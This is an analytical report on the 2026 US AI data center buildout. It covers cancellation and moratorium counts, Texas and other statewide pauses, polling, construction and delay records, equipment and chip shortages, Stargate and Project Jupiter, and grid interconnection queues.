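| Heatmap News | January to September 2026 | | At least $260 billion | Canceled |
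| Relae | Third quarter of 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Canceled |

Some of these publishers sell the details. Data Center Watch charged $2,500 for its report on the second quarter of 2025, and Heatmap Pro is a commercial service. Both businesses gain from large totals, because customers pay for information about a risk when they think it is large. Campaigners gain from large totals too. Random Length News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that a policy director at Food and Water Watch, which opposes AI data centers, cited the cancellations as proof of a growing movement. The choice of what to include in a headline total matters a good deal, although these incentives don't make the figures wrong.

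### From announced dollars to lost capacity

Announced investment is only planned spending, and a developer can announce a $10 billion campus before it has a tenant, a power contract or a loan, and lose little if the county refuses. Announcements also differ in whether they include the chips. Heatmap's $260 billion would pay for about 7 GW if it includes chips, at $38 billion a gigawatt, or nearly 19 GW if it covers only buildings and electrical equipment, at roughly $14 billion a gigawatt.

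Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time*, from a company that tracks energy and data center projects, puts the full cost of this year's construction starts at about $1 trillion, including equipment. Cancellations were therefore about a quarter as large as starts in dollars, or more if the canceled sums leave out chips. The hyperscalers' capex, which press reports often use instead, is only a rough comparison because this year's capex mostly pays for sites approved earlier, while a canceled project would have spent its money over several years.

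Adding delays to cancellations makes the totals even larger. Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found that opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects over two years and delayed $46 billion, or 72% of the total. A combined figure counts a project delayed by three months the same as one that is never built. Some opposition causes little delay. Fortune reported that construction of a $16 billion data center in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after residents voted against it.

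A single project can also produce several recorded cancellations. The hypothetical developer from earlier needs 12 sites for a $1 trillion cluster and applies at 18 to be safe. If it builds on 12, six go unused. Each site represents a twelfth of $1 trillion, so a tracker could record up to $500 billion of canceled investment even though the developer built the whole cluster. A project that is refused in one county and moves to the next inflates the count in the same way on a smaller scale, because nobody subtracts the refusal when building starts elsewhere.

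Most of the projects in the older counts were also too small for a leading training cluster. Heatmap Pro found 25 cancellations in 2025, totaling at least 4.7 GW, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). They averaged about 190 MW, less than a sixth of Colossus 2. Sites of that size can still run models for users, or form part of a training cluster if developers link them.

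Relae's breakdown is the most useful for separating government from private decisions. Of the 16 projects it counted in the third quarter, local governments denied seven and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. The eleven that were denied or banned clearly ran into a government barrier, although some might not have found a lender anyway. The withdrawals are harder to classify, because a developer may have expected a refusal, or may have lost its tenant or financing and blamed local opposition.

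Other errors make the totals too low. Developers disclose the planned investment for only about 60% of data center projects, according to Heatmap News. If the other 40% were the same average size, the total would rise from $260 billion to about $430 billion. That is probably too high, because developers tend to publicize their largest projects. Heatmap's count also leaves out some projects stalled by the pauses in Texas and New York, and no tracker can count the developers who never applied.

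### Moratoriums before anyone applies

Moratoriums are easier to verify than dollar values because each leaves a legal text. Michael Bommarito, who is affiliated with Stanford's center for legal informatics, has published a free dataset of them. The accompanying working paper, *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), describes using AI agents to collect about 4,400 ordinances, resolutions, minutes and news articles from all 50 states, then reading 348 moratorium texts line by line and sorting their clauses into 44 types. The paper also covers renewable energy and battery storage, so not all 348 texts are data center moratoriums. It dates from April, when Bommarito warned that local governments were adopting new moratoriums almost weekly.

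Later counts also show that moratoriums have spread quickly. By August, almost 40 local governments in Georgia alone had approved some form of moratorium, according to a Georgia Tech tracker cited in Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). The National League of Cities found very few places where a proposed moratorium had failed. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by then most states had at least one city or county with a pause.

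The terms of moratoriums vary a lot. Charlotte, North Carolina, adopted a 150-day pause that exempts existing projects, while Independence County, Arkansas, banned new data centers through 2031, although nobody had proposed one there. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists several such preemptive measures. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in a neighboring town across the Minnesota border, and Harpersville, Alabama, acted after developers approached its neighbors.

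These bans don't cancel any projects, so they don't add to the dollar totals, but they remove sites that a developer might have turned to after a refusal elsewhere. They also weaken the assumption that each town decides independently. When a proposal in one town leads the next town to pass its own ban, moving a project a few miles gets harder.

Developers have begun to sue over local data center bans. In May, Hill County, southwest of Dallas, passed a one-year ban on data center construction in its unincorporated areas, where it faced eight potential projects (Lee 2026, *Texas county passes 1-year data center construction ban*). A developer sued and the county rescinded the ban, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. The lawsuits mostly question whether local officials have the power to pass such bans. That argument may not work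 against a state, which has broader powers than a county.

### Maine, New York and Texas

Fourteen states had bills for a data center pause or moratorium in 2026, according to Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria*. Maine's legislature was the first to pass one, on April 14, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it ten days later. In New York, both chambers passed a broad data center bill on June 4, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. Governor Kathy Hochul has since started a year-long statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers.

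Texas matters far more to the national total, since the research firm SemiAnalysis expected it to provide nearly 30% of American data center capacity due in 2028. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had spent years attracting the industry. On August 3 he stopped new data centers from connecting to the state grid and ordered an audit of their power demand, environmental effects and tax breaks, according to CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race*. He later added a temporary ban on state air permits. In Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026), critics said the pause had no clear timeline or means of enforcement and didn't apply to most mid-size projects.

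Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised to halt all data center approvals until the legislature passes new laws. She takes office on January 19, shortly after the audit is due to end. Extending the pause is largely within her authority, but ending tax breaks and giving towns more say will probably require legislation, and Republicans still control the Senate. The session runs until May 2027, so the pause could easily last several more months.

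Analysts disagree about how much capacity a pause in Texas would affect. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* puts the state's planned capacity at 88.4 GW. *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval*, by Doan, Ford and Eckhouse, reports that Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research thinks about 13 GW is immediately exposed. The energy research firm Modo Energy counts 25 GW under construction, 4.6 GW with permits, and 90 GW only announced or submitted for grid studies, according to Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers*. The grid operator's queue held 474 GW of requests, about five times the state's peak demand. Much of the disagreement is probably about how far along a project must be before a pause would harm it.

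Johnson expects projects with power, permits and steel to continue. Those with power but no state environmental permit would be delayed by 12 to 18 months, and those with neither would "probably go to Louisiana, Oklahoma or nowhere". Brandt Vermillion of Modo Energy told Zeitlin that if Hinojosa spares permitted projects, supply problems, such as getting enough chips, would be a bigger worry. On that reading, the Texas pause is a real barrier but not yet the main limit on construction.

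### The November elections

In nine states, the current or incoming governor has ordered or pledged a pause on new data centers. Cleanview finds that these states hold 158.6 GW of planned capacity, or 41% of the national pipeline. Texas accounts for more than half of the nine states' capacity. OpenAI's entire pipeline is in states whose new governors backed a pause. Most of the pledges cover new construction, so projects already under construction are less exposed. Most are also temporary, lasting until the states write new rules, and some governors will have to negotiate those rules with Republican legislatures.

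The pledges could also affect developers who want to avoid the grid, because a gas plant at a data center needs an air permit, often from an office that reports to the governor. In states with pauses coming, 56.1 GW of the planned capacity includes on-site gas.

Data centers were directly on the ballot in 41 local elections, and the side that wanted limits won at least 36, according to Cleanview's tally of unofficial results. The affected projects of known size total less than 2 GW, most of it from Meta's planned 1.4 GW campus in Piqua, Ohio. About 67% of voters there supported a charter amendment aimed at the campus, and they recalled the mayor and two other commissioners. The campus would be about the size of Colossus 2, so opposition does reach sites large enough for leading training clusters. On election night, Effingham County, Georgia, postponed a decision on the site plan for an even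 larger project, OpenAI's 3.2 GW Camellia.

Data centers' effect on the bigger races is less clear. Heatmap News' *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) concludes that they probably didn't change many votes, although Democrats used them heavily in attack ads. Voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Officials may still respond to what they believe happened, and a county commissioner who has watched voters recall a neighboring mayor has a strong reason to refuse the next data center application.

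### What pollsters asked

Polls show broad opposition, but they asked about different things. The table gives each question as news reports describe it.

| Poll | Who answered | What the question covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, May 2026 | Americans | Data centers being built in their communities | Seven in ten disapproved |
| Heatmap Pro and Embold Research, August 2026 | Americans | A data center being built near where they live | 75% would oppose it |
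| University of Houston, October 2026 | Likely Texas voters | Limits on the number of data centers that can be built in the state | 79% supported limits |
| Reuters/Ipsos, November 2026 | Registered voters | Limiting construction of data centers used to power AI | 42% called it very important or their most important issue |
| NBC and SSRS exit poll, November 2026 | Voters nationwide | Construction of a new data center in their community | 76% opposed it |

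TechRadar reported a lower figure in August, with 59% opposed to AI data centers in their own community. Heatmap had found Americans roughly evenly split a year earlier, and that change is more striking than the differences between polls.

Three of the five questions concern data centers in the respondent's own community. People who oppose one nearby may not oppose them everywhere, so these results are better evidence of how hard it will be to find sites than of support for a national limit. The Texas question covers the whole state, and its result is just as lopsided. The Reuters/Ipsos question measures how much people care, and the share there is lower, at 42%.

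As reported, none of the questions mentioned any benefit residents would get in return. One percent of the cost of a one-gigawatt data center is about $380 million, a large sum for a rural county, so developers could afford to offer much more than they usually mention in public hearings. Money may not be enough, however. Voters in Ashville, Ohio, rejected a deal with the developer EdgeConneX by about 82%. A developer needs consent from a dozen or so places with power and land, rather than from most of the country.

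### Fewer data centers, or the same number elsewhere

Opposition could reduce total computing capacity or only change where firms build it. Cancellation counts look the same in both cases, so nationwide construction starts are better evidence. Cleanview examines satellite images every month and records a start when the foundation and steel go up.

Developers started building 8.4 GW of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, 28% less than the record 11.7 GW in the second. The number of buildings started fell from 96 to 65. The drop coincided with the surge in cancellations that Heatmap reported, but the timing doesn't show that opposition caused it. Starts were still 55% higher than a year earlier. In October they rose to 4.6 GW, the second-highest month on record, while the Texas pause was still in force. One of October's largest starts was a 450-megawatt building in Abilene, Texas. Three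 buildings made up over a third of that month's total, so starting them a few weeks earlier would have moved over 1.5 GW from the fourth quarter to the third.

About 58 GW of data center capacity is under construction, almost as much as the 65 GW already operating. Opposition has not stopped growth so far, but it may have slowed it. Nobody knows how many data centers firms would have started without the refusals.

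Share prices are a rough test of what investors expected. Hinojosa's surprise victory changed the expected rules in Texas overnight, while chip supply and customers' demand stayed the same. Shares in Samsung and SK Hynix, which make memory for AI chips, then fell by as much as 4%, and TSMC's fell too, according to Doan and colleagues. If data centers would simply move to other states, their owners might lose money on land in Texas, but chipmakers would sell as many chips as before. Shares in companies closer to the construction also fell in the days after the vote, CoreWeave's by almost 19% and Oracle's by 9%, Zeitlin reports.

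This suggests that investors expected at least some delay or reduction in total construction, not just the relocation of projects. The evidence is weak because Democrats also took both houses of Congress that night, which made federal regulation and higher taxes more likely, and Nasdaq 100 futures fell by 2.2%.

The argument that opposition will limit capacity from 2028 depends on the delay between deciding to build a data center and opening it, which Cleanview puts at two years. Refusals in 2026 affect projects at an early stage, so they would barely reduce capacity in 2027 and would start to reduce it noticeably in 2028. Statewide pauses also make it harder for developers to move projects elsewhere. If 41% of the hypothetical developer's 18 candidate sites were in states with a pause, it would lose seven and have eleven left, one fewer than it needs. It would have to start with about 30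 candidates to restore its 95% chance of success.

That developer could probably find more sites. Planned capacity outside the nine states is nearly 230 GW, about six times what a trillion-dollar cluster would need, including cooling. Companies announce far more than they build, so much of this capacity may never be built, and other firms want the same sites. But candidates who supported a moratorium lost in Oklahoma, Florida and Alabama, and several other states never held a vote on one. The displacement argument still looks stronger for a single cluster, but losing 41% of the good sites is more serious for the industry as a whole, which wants to use most of them at once.

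The length of the pauses will matter more than the number of states that adopt them. If construction takes 1 to 3.6 years, a site that must deliver its first gigawatt by mid-2030 has to start between late 2026 and mid-2029, depending on how quickly it can be built. A Texas pause that ends in May 2027 would make the slowest builders about half a year late but would still leave the fastest enough time. If the pause lasted until 2029, only the fastest could still build there in time.

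## Construction records: what gets built late, and why

Refusals and moratoriums mostly stop data centers that nobody has started building. Construction records cover projects that got further, and show how long the work takes and what delays it. If projects also run late in places that welcome them, something other than getting permission is slowing them down.

### How much opens on time

In the past, about 72% of data centers due to open within four quarters opened on time, according to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026). The bank expects that share to fall to about 60% for capacity due within a year and 50% for capacity due within two years. It uses schedules from Aterio, a research company that tracks each site's permits, announcements and satellite images.

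Developers can build a record amount of capacity even when few projects finish on time. Goldman Sachs still expects them to add 13.6 GW in 2026 and 36.3 GW in 2027, up from 8.5 GW in 2025. The bank calls these additions scheduled, but the figures seem to account for delays already. The 2.2 GW that opened in the first quarter of 2026 and the 11.5 GW that the bank expects for the rest of the year, after discounting for delays, total 13.7 GW, almost exactly the 2026 figure.

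About 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 had not begun construction by August 2026, according to JPMorgan figures that CNN's David Goldman reports in *Americans are rallying against data centers. Surprisingly few are actually getting built*. A data center normally takes 18 to 24 months to build once it has its permits, so one that broke ground that September would open in the spring of 2028 at the earliest. At normal speed, only about 40% of the 2027 capacity could open on time, somewhat less than Goldman Sachs expects. But JPMorgan looked at which projects were under construction at one point in time, while Goldman Sachs took a schedule and discounted it for delays. Goldman Sachs also thinks heavy spending could cut construction time to as little as a year, in which case some projects that hadn't started by August could still open in 2027.

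SemiAnalysis thinks developers could add more than 50 GW in 2027 and considers nearly half of that, a little under 25 GW, well advanced. Goldman Sachs' forecast of 36.3 GW falls between those two figures. JPMorgan's estimate is a share of plans that may never have been realistic, so the three estimates don't conflict much.

The claim that half of 2026's American capacity was delayed or canceled has a weaker basis. In February, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that up to 11 GW of the capacity announced worldwide for 2026 showed no sign of construction. The figure came from the data company Sightline Climate, whose analyst Wang (2026) concluded in *Data center outlook* that 30 to 50% of the 2026 pipeline was unlikely to open that year. Some later articles described late projects as canceled, but Sightline had counted only nine cancellations, according to Latitude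 Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*.

SemiAnalysis objects to Sightline's list itself. Sightline found that about 5 GW of the 12 GW due in the United States in 2026 was under construction, but Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, say that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than that. They think the list consists mostly of large public announcements, many from inexperienced developers who were always likely to miss their dates. SemiAnalysis's own forecast of what hyperscalers would build for themselves by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months. That forecast could still be wrong, and SemiAnalysis sells it to investors, but its criticism of the list is convincing because other counts are much higher. BloombergNEF's *AI data center build advances at full speed*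 puts American capacity under construction at 15.9 GW, and Cleanview's figure for November is 58 GW. Different dates and definitions explain some of the gap, but any percentage of "planned capacity" also depends heavily on which projects are counted.

### How much of the pipeline is real

American developers are planning 565 GW of data centers, more than ten times the power data centers use today. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a real estate professor at Columbia Business School, expects them to build about 180 GW over the next decade and calls two-thirds of the pipeline "implausible", according to CNN's Goldman. In his September paper, *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), he estimates that developers will complete 183 GW by 2032 and another 118 GW later. If the later projects are part of the same 565 GW, he expects more than half of the pipeline to be built eventually, and some of the two-thirds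 he calls implausible would be late rather than never built.

The estimate starts from lists of individual projects. For the March draft of the paper, Van Nieuwerburgh used data from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government energy laboratory, which combines commercial databases of data centers with maps of power lines and fiber networks. The data showed about 50 GW installed, 36 GW under construction and up to 200 GW that developers might add between 2026 and 2032. He multiplied capacity by $41 billion per gigawatt, based on a cost of $8.2 billion for a typical 200-megawatt AI campus. At that price, the 183 GW would cost $7.5 trillion. His total for 2025–2032 is $10.3 trillion, so about $2.8 trillion would go to projects that open after 2032.

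Even plausible plans may not get funded. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the AI industry would need about $3.7 trillion in annual revenue by 2032 to earn the expected return, according to CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue is around $100 billion and would have to grow by roughly 80% a year. If it doesn't, lenders could stop funding even sites that have land, power and permits.

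Other forecasters are more cautious. Adding his 183 GW to the 57 GW already installed gives 240 GW in 2032, but BloombergNEF expects only 194 GW in 2035, according to Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand*. Even that is 83% higher than its forecast from the previous December. Aurora Energy Research cut 780 GW of announcements to 277 GW by removing the most speculative, according to Latitude Media's *The data center boom has a newcomer problem*. Newcomers with very little operating experience account for 145 GW of the 277 GW.

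Much of the excess comes from duplicate requests. The energy economist Severin Borenstein said at a conference in August that developers file requests with several utilities at once and build wherever power becomes available first, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated* (2026). In April, the Texas grid operator was studying more than 410 GW of requests from large customers, and SemiAnalysis considered 311 GW of data center demand there to be phantom. New filings slowed after a state law required applicants to show that they controlled a site and to pay at least $100,000 for a study. The law made applying harder but probably prevented few data centers from being built nationwide, since $100,000 is a small sum for a firm about to spend billions.

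A trillion-dollar cluster that needed 31 to 39 GW, including cooling, would take 17 to 21% of the capacity Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States to complete by 2032. His estimate doesn't rule that out, but the builder would need a much larger share of the country's sites, crews and equipment than any single project has now.

### What satellite images show

Satellite images are a good check on announcements because they show what developers have built. Epoch AI combines them with permit records to date each stage of construction and estimate how much power a site can use. Cooling equipment is especially useful because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the number and size of the chillers and fans indicate how much computing equipment a building can run. Permits add details that are hard to see from above, such as the capacity of backup generators.

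By September 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. The largest went from empty land to operation in less than two years, although some needed 3.6 years to reach 1 GW. The International Energy Agency also uses satellite images to track 93 large AI sites. Their capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years and should reach 50 GW when complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. These records mostly leave out projects that stalled before construction, so they are better evidence of how fast a firm can build once it starts than of how long an average project takes.

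The fastest builders are well ahead of the rest. In *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) estimate that SpaceX's MiniHard building in the Memphis area, which began to rise in March 2026, was on course for 450 to 500 megawatts after about five months. They expect SpaceX to have about 10 GW by the end of 2027, up from 2 GW a year earlier. The company would have to search the whole country for land with gas and easy permitting, so even the fastest builder may have more trouble finding a good site than a construction crew.

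Most developers are slower, and some promise dates they can't meet. DataOne, which had never built a data center in the United States, planned one in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius. In March 2025 it promised 25 megawatts by July, 50 by September and 100 by the end of the year. Late deliveries from suppliers added two months. The outer shell went up quickly, but installing the mechanical and electrical equipment took much longer. In mid-December, a satellite image showed that workers were still adding the chillers for the second 25 megawatts. SemiAnalysis estimates that DataOne finished the first 50-megawatt building in January or February 2026, after 10 or 11 months instead of the planned four. This was still faster than usual for the industry.

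The causes are harder to separate at a site in Denton, Texas, that Core Scientific was preparing for CoreWeave. The company first cited permitting problems and design changes for Nvidia's GB200 chips, and later blamed the weather and construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that an exploding transformer also contributed. Their satellite image from late October 2025 showed several buildings without chillers, two months before Core Scientific was due to deliver 250 megawatts. Permits played a part, but equipment and construction problems were still delaying the site after the company said it had resolved the permitting problems.

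### Permits, transformers and electricians

Goldman Sachs names shortages of supplies and labor as the most common causes of delay. CNN reports that the bank also considers construction permits a bigger hurdle than outright bans. These statements are consistent, because the second compares only government barriers. SemiAnalysis attributes many more delays to newcomers' unrealistic schedules. PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* reports that executives who spoke to the Financial Times named permits, local opposition, labor, power and equipment as causes of delay, but it does not rank them.

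These rankings probably understate how much permits slow construction. Permitting typically takes one to two years and construction 12 to 14 months, according to S&P Global. A developer who knows that a permit will take two years schedules for it, so the wait doesn't make the project late. A transformer that arrives six months late therefore counts as a delay and a slow but predictable permit does not, even though eliminating the permit would save more time. This makes on-time rates a poor guide to how much faster firms could build under different rules.

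Waiting for electricity can take much longer than either. Grid connections take seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, according to SemiAnalysis, and a gas-fired power plant takes about six years from planning to completion, according to S&P Global. Van Nieuwerburgh considers electricity infrastructure, rather than land, the binding limit in many places. In a Deloitte survey, data center companies put slow construction of power capacity among their three greatest challenges. Power companies ranked supply chains second.

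Regulators add some of this time. State and federal officials now take longer to decide what data centers should pay for electricity, which Moody's calls a new source of potential delay, according to The Straits Times' *America’s AI boom needs $140b in new power plants, new estimate shows*. Moody's estimates that the country will need $110 billion of new power plants for data centers through 2030, which could raise electricity costs by $25–30 billion a year. Data centers would directly cover up to $15 billion of that increase. Officials have reason to be careful, because a quick decision could leave households paying more of the rest.

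But officials can't fix a shortage of transformers by approving projects. JPMorgan found that waits for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid had tripled. Tap-changer bushings, a part inside large transformers, now take three to five years to arrive, and several major manufacturers have sold out their main equipment lines for the next three or four years. Hitachi Energy announced a new plant in Virginia in September 2025 but doesn't expect to open it until 2028.

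Buyers can still pay to get ahead of other buyers. SemiAnalysis reports that customers commonly pay 10 to 15% upfront to hold a place in the queue for on-site power equipment. Batteries, transformers and circuit breakers together make up less than 10% of a data center's construction cost, according to Futurism, so a hyperscaler could pay double for them without hurting the project much. A smaller developer would then wait longer, because the factory makes the same number of transformers either way. Some American buyers have increased the available supply by ordering from Chinese manufacturers, usually without publicizing it. Import rules could cut off that supply, so the shortage also depends partly on government policy.

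The estimates for labor are more extreme. CNN's Goldman cites the American Edge Project, an advocacy group for AI data centers, which estimates that meeting the planned dates would take 500,000 more electricians, 550,000 more plumbers and 300,000 more welders. This assumes the planned dates hold, but most forecasters think a large share of those projects will never be built. The shortage on actual sites is easier to believe. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told CNN that some clients build around the clock but can do nothing "if all the labor is tied up in existing projects". In Abilene, Texas, hyperscalers pay inflated wages and house workers on site, but this mainly draws electricians away from work elsewhere. Factory-made sections help more, because assembling them takes fewer skilled workers.

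### Why chips and memory can't arrive sooner

A finished building with power also needs chips. TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI processors, and CNN's Goldman reports that they remain in short supply. High-bandwidth memory has risen from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63%, according to Epoch AI, but newer chips carry more memory, so the increase doesn't prove a shortage. Rental prices for AI chips have risen this year, which is stronger evidence of a shortage because chips normally lose value as they age. Customers probably wouldn't pay more for old chips if they could easily buy new ones.

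Easier permits for American data centers can't relieve this shortage within two years, because they don't increase chip production in Taiwan or memory production in South Korea. A chip factory takes at least two years to build, so most of the chips and memory that arrive before the end of 2028 will come from factories that already exist or are under construction.

More money doesn't help much in that time either. Manufacturers can get only slightly more out of existing factories, so a developer who offers a higher price mostly gets chips that another buyer would have had.

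Over a longer period, expected profit determines how many factories get built. A memory manufacturer that expects three good years followed by a collapse won't start a plant that takes three years to build, however high prices are today. The shortage in 2027 and 2028 therefore partly reflects what suppliers believed about AI in 2024 and 2025.

The insurance broker Howden expects new supply to ease the shortage of chips and memory by late 2027 or early 2028 and sees electricity as the longer-lasting problem, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. Patel expects the opposite, with ASML's machines limiting chip production by 2028 or 2029. Both could be partly right, because new factories might meet the demand suppliers foresaw when they started building and still be too small if developers keep doubling their orders.

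For now, at least one major buyer, Microsoft, has cash left over but is waiting for buildings. By early August it had signed contracts this year for more than 10 GW, worth about $300 billion, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. Most of that capacity is due in late 2027 and 2028, and Microsoft couldn't get several gigawatts running by the end of this year by signing a new contract today.

### Stargate

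Stargate is the $500 billion program to build data centers for OpenAI. In April 2026 it had six American sites under construction and 0.3 GW operating in Abilene, about 3% of the more than 9 GW that Epoch AI projected by 2029. To reach 9 GW by the end of 2029, it would have to add about 2.4 GW a year, nearly twice the size of Colossus 2. That pace is ambitious for one group of companies but no longer far-fetched, since the whole country may add 36 GW in 2027.

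Abilene received permission and funding. Its builders have since had to compete for workers, as the wages and on-site housing show. Progress in the spring was much slower at the two other Texas sites with published satellite evidence.

The first is a 1.4 GW campus of ten buildings in Shackelford County that Oracle is to supply to OpenAI. Delivery was planned for the second half of 2026. In early April, images showed six cleared plots, only one with signs of construction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40 percent of AI data center*. SynMax, the analytics company that studied the images, thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. In Milam County, where 1.2 GW is planned, SynMax could see only one building under construction.

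SynMax compares the images with typical construction times from the research group IIR Energy, and found possible delays at 40% of the sites it examined. OpenAI, Oracle and the energy developer SB Energy all said their projects were on schedule. They have an obvious reason to say so, but a company can also catch up by bringing in more crews or finishing buildings in a different order. At Nebius's site, however, a completed shell made the project look further along than it was.

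Crews had already cleared land and started a building at the Texas sites, so a complete lack of permission is unlikely to explain the slow progress. The images don't show whether the cause was late equipment, a shortage of workers or a sponsor in no hurry to spend. None of these records mentions a lender withdrawing from Stargate, although a company that had lost its funding might well blame the supply chain. Permission could become a greater problem if Texas extends its pause on new data centers to projects already under construction.

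### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter, Stargate's New Mexico campus, is the clearest case of government rules delaying a large, funded project. It is a $165 billion plan by Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure in Doña Ana County. The campus is meant to run entirely on its own gas-fired power, so it does not have to wait for a grid connection, but it needs air permits, generating equipment and a new pipeline. The public plan was to start construction in late 2025 and operations in late 2026.

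Knuhtsen and colleagues reconstructed what happened from official filings:

| Date | Event | Kind of obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Green Chile Ventures, probably an Oracle subsidiary, signs an agreement with the pipeline company Transwestern for gas by August 15, 2026 | None yet |
| November 2025 | The state receives applications for two gas plants. One lists 34 turbines, with the models "depending on availability for purchase" | Equipment |
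| December 2025 | The state warns that both plants could emit far more pollution than the limits the developer proposed | Permission |
| March 2026 | The State Land Office refuses to let the pipeline cross state land. Three days later, the environment department moves its decision on the plants from April to July and orders a public hearing | Permission, with local opposition |
| April 2026 | Federal energy regulators object that the pipeline lacks approval from the state's historic preservation office. Oracle replaces the turbines with fuel cells | Permission and equipment |
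| May 2026 | The federal regulator begins a full review of the pipeline | Permission |

The trouble with the air permits came partly from how the developer divided the project. A plant that emits 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year is a major source and faces a stricter review. The developer applied for permits for two separate plants, with limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons. The state calculated that they could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and thought limits so close to the threshold would be hard to enforce. It also received about 7,155 public comments. A single application as a major source might have taken longer at the start, but the attempt to avoid one failed and delayed the project by several months.

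In April, Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and applied instead to use fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which would emit about 37 tons a year. Oracle could solve this part of the problem by paying for different equipment, which also meant that the project no longer had to find 34 turbines in a market where buyers wait years for them.

It couldn't avoid the need for the pipeline by spending more, because the fuel cells need the same gas, 400,000 dekatherms a day. That is enough for about 2.4 GW if the cells turn half of the gas's energy into electricity. Transwestern had asked for fast-track approval but missed the May deadline for getting the historic preservation office's consent. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission then demanded a study of routes that avoid state land. Transwestern has said under oath that no workable alternative exists.

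SemiAnalysis now expects the project to get its first power in 2029. On June 10, Oracle was still telling investors that it would deliver capacity to its customer in the first half of 2027, which was already a revised date. If SemiAnalysis is right, the project will miss that date by about two years. Epoch AI projected 9 GW for Stargate before the full pipeline review began.

Officials could end most of the remaining wait by approving the route, so the wait counts as a government barrier under the test of who could end it. But the campus might not have opened in 2026 even if they had approved everything at once. Transwestern would still have had to build the pipeline, and in November 2025 the developer hadn't settled which turbines it could buy. Faster approval might have saved two years, but probably not all the time lost since the original date.

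Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a delay like this rare for a project with so much money behind it. Opponents far more often stop plans that have no equipment on order and no agreement for power. But projects of several gigawatts are more vulnerable to such delays than ordinary ones, because few existing pipelines or substations can supply them. Developers need new ones, which cross land belonging to people and agencies that get nothing from the data center. A refusal by any of them can hold up the whole site.

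## What firms pay to avoid waiting for the grid

Oracle planned Project Jupiter without a grid connection, which avoided the long wait for one but exposed the project to long waits for air permits and a pipeline. Many developers now make the same choice, although generating their own power usually costs more than buying it from a utility. If a firm pays double for electricity to open a year sooner, that is stronger evidence that it values speed than its complaints about permits, which it can exaggerate without losing anything.

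### From application to connection

A developer that wants grid power applies to the local utility. Engineers at the utility or the regional grid operator add the data center to a computer model of the grid at peak demand and look for equipment that would overload. The developer gets an estimate of the upgrade costs and decides whether to continue. A second study works out the physical connection and produces another price. If the developer accepts that price, it signs an agreement and the utility starts the upgrades. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) describes these steps for power plants, which have their own queue, but large customers go through a similar process.

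State utility commissions and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission set the rules for connecting to the grid. One rule is that grid operators handle applications in the order they arrive, almost free of charge. The largest grid operator, PJM, covers an area stretching from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina, including the data centers of Northern Virginia. ERCOT runs the grid that supplies 90% of the electricity in Texas.

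The best statistics on waiting times cover power plants. The median plant waited 55 months for its connection in 2023, up from less than 20 months in 2005, and reaching a signed agreement alone took 34 months. ERCOT is faster than other operators, partly because plants that agree to cut their output when lines are full can connect before the upgrades are finished.

Figures for data centers are rougher. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) reports that developers in Texas were requesting tens of gigawatts a month in late 2025, but barely more than one gigawatt had been approved in the previous 12 months. The governor's pause has since stopped new connections in Texas.

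Even a promised date may slip. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) describes utilities that offer 500 megawatts for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because they can't get transformers or circuit breakers sooner. The developer may have posted large financial guarantees by then, while the utility often pays no penalty for being late.

### Why developers apply for power they won't use

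Developers withdrew 72% of the connection requests they had submitted since 2000, according to Works in Progress. Some requests were for projects with no customer yet, and others were duplicates. In mid-2024 the utility AEP Ohio had 35 GW of requests from large customers, but the customers requesting 68% of that capacity controlled no land.

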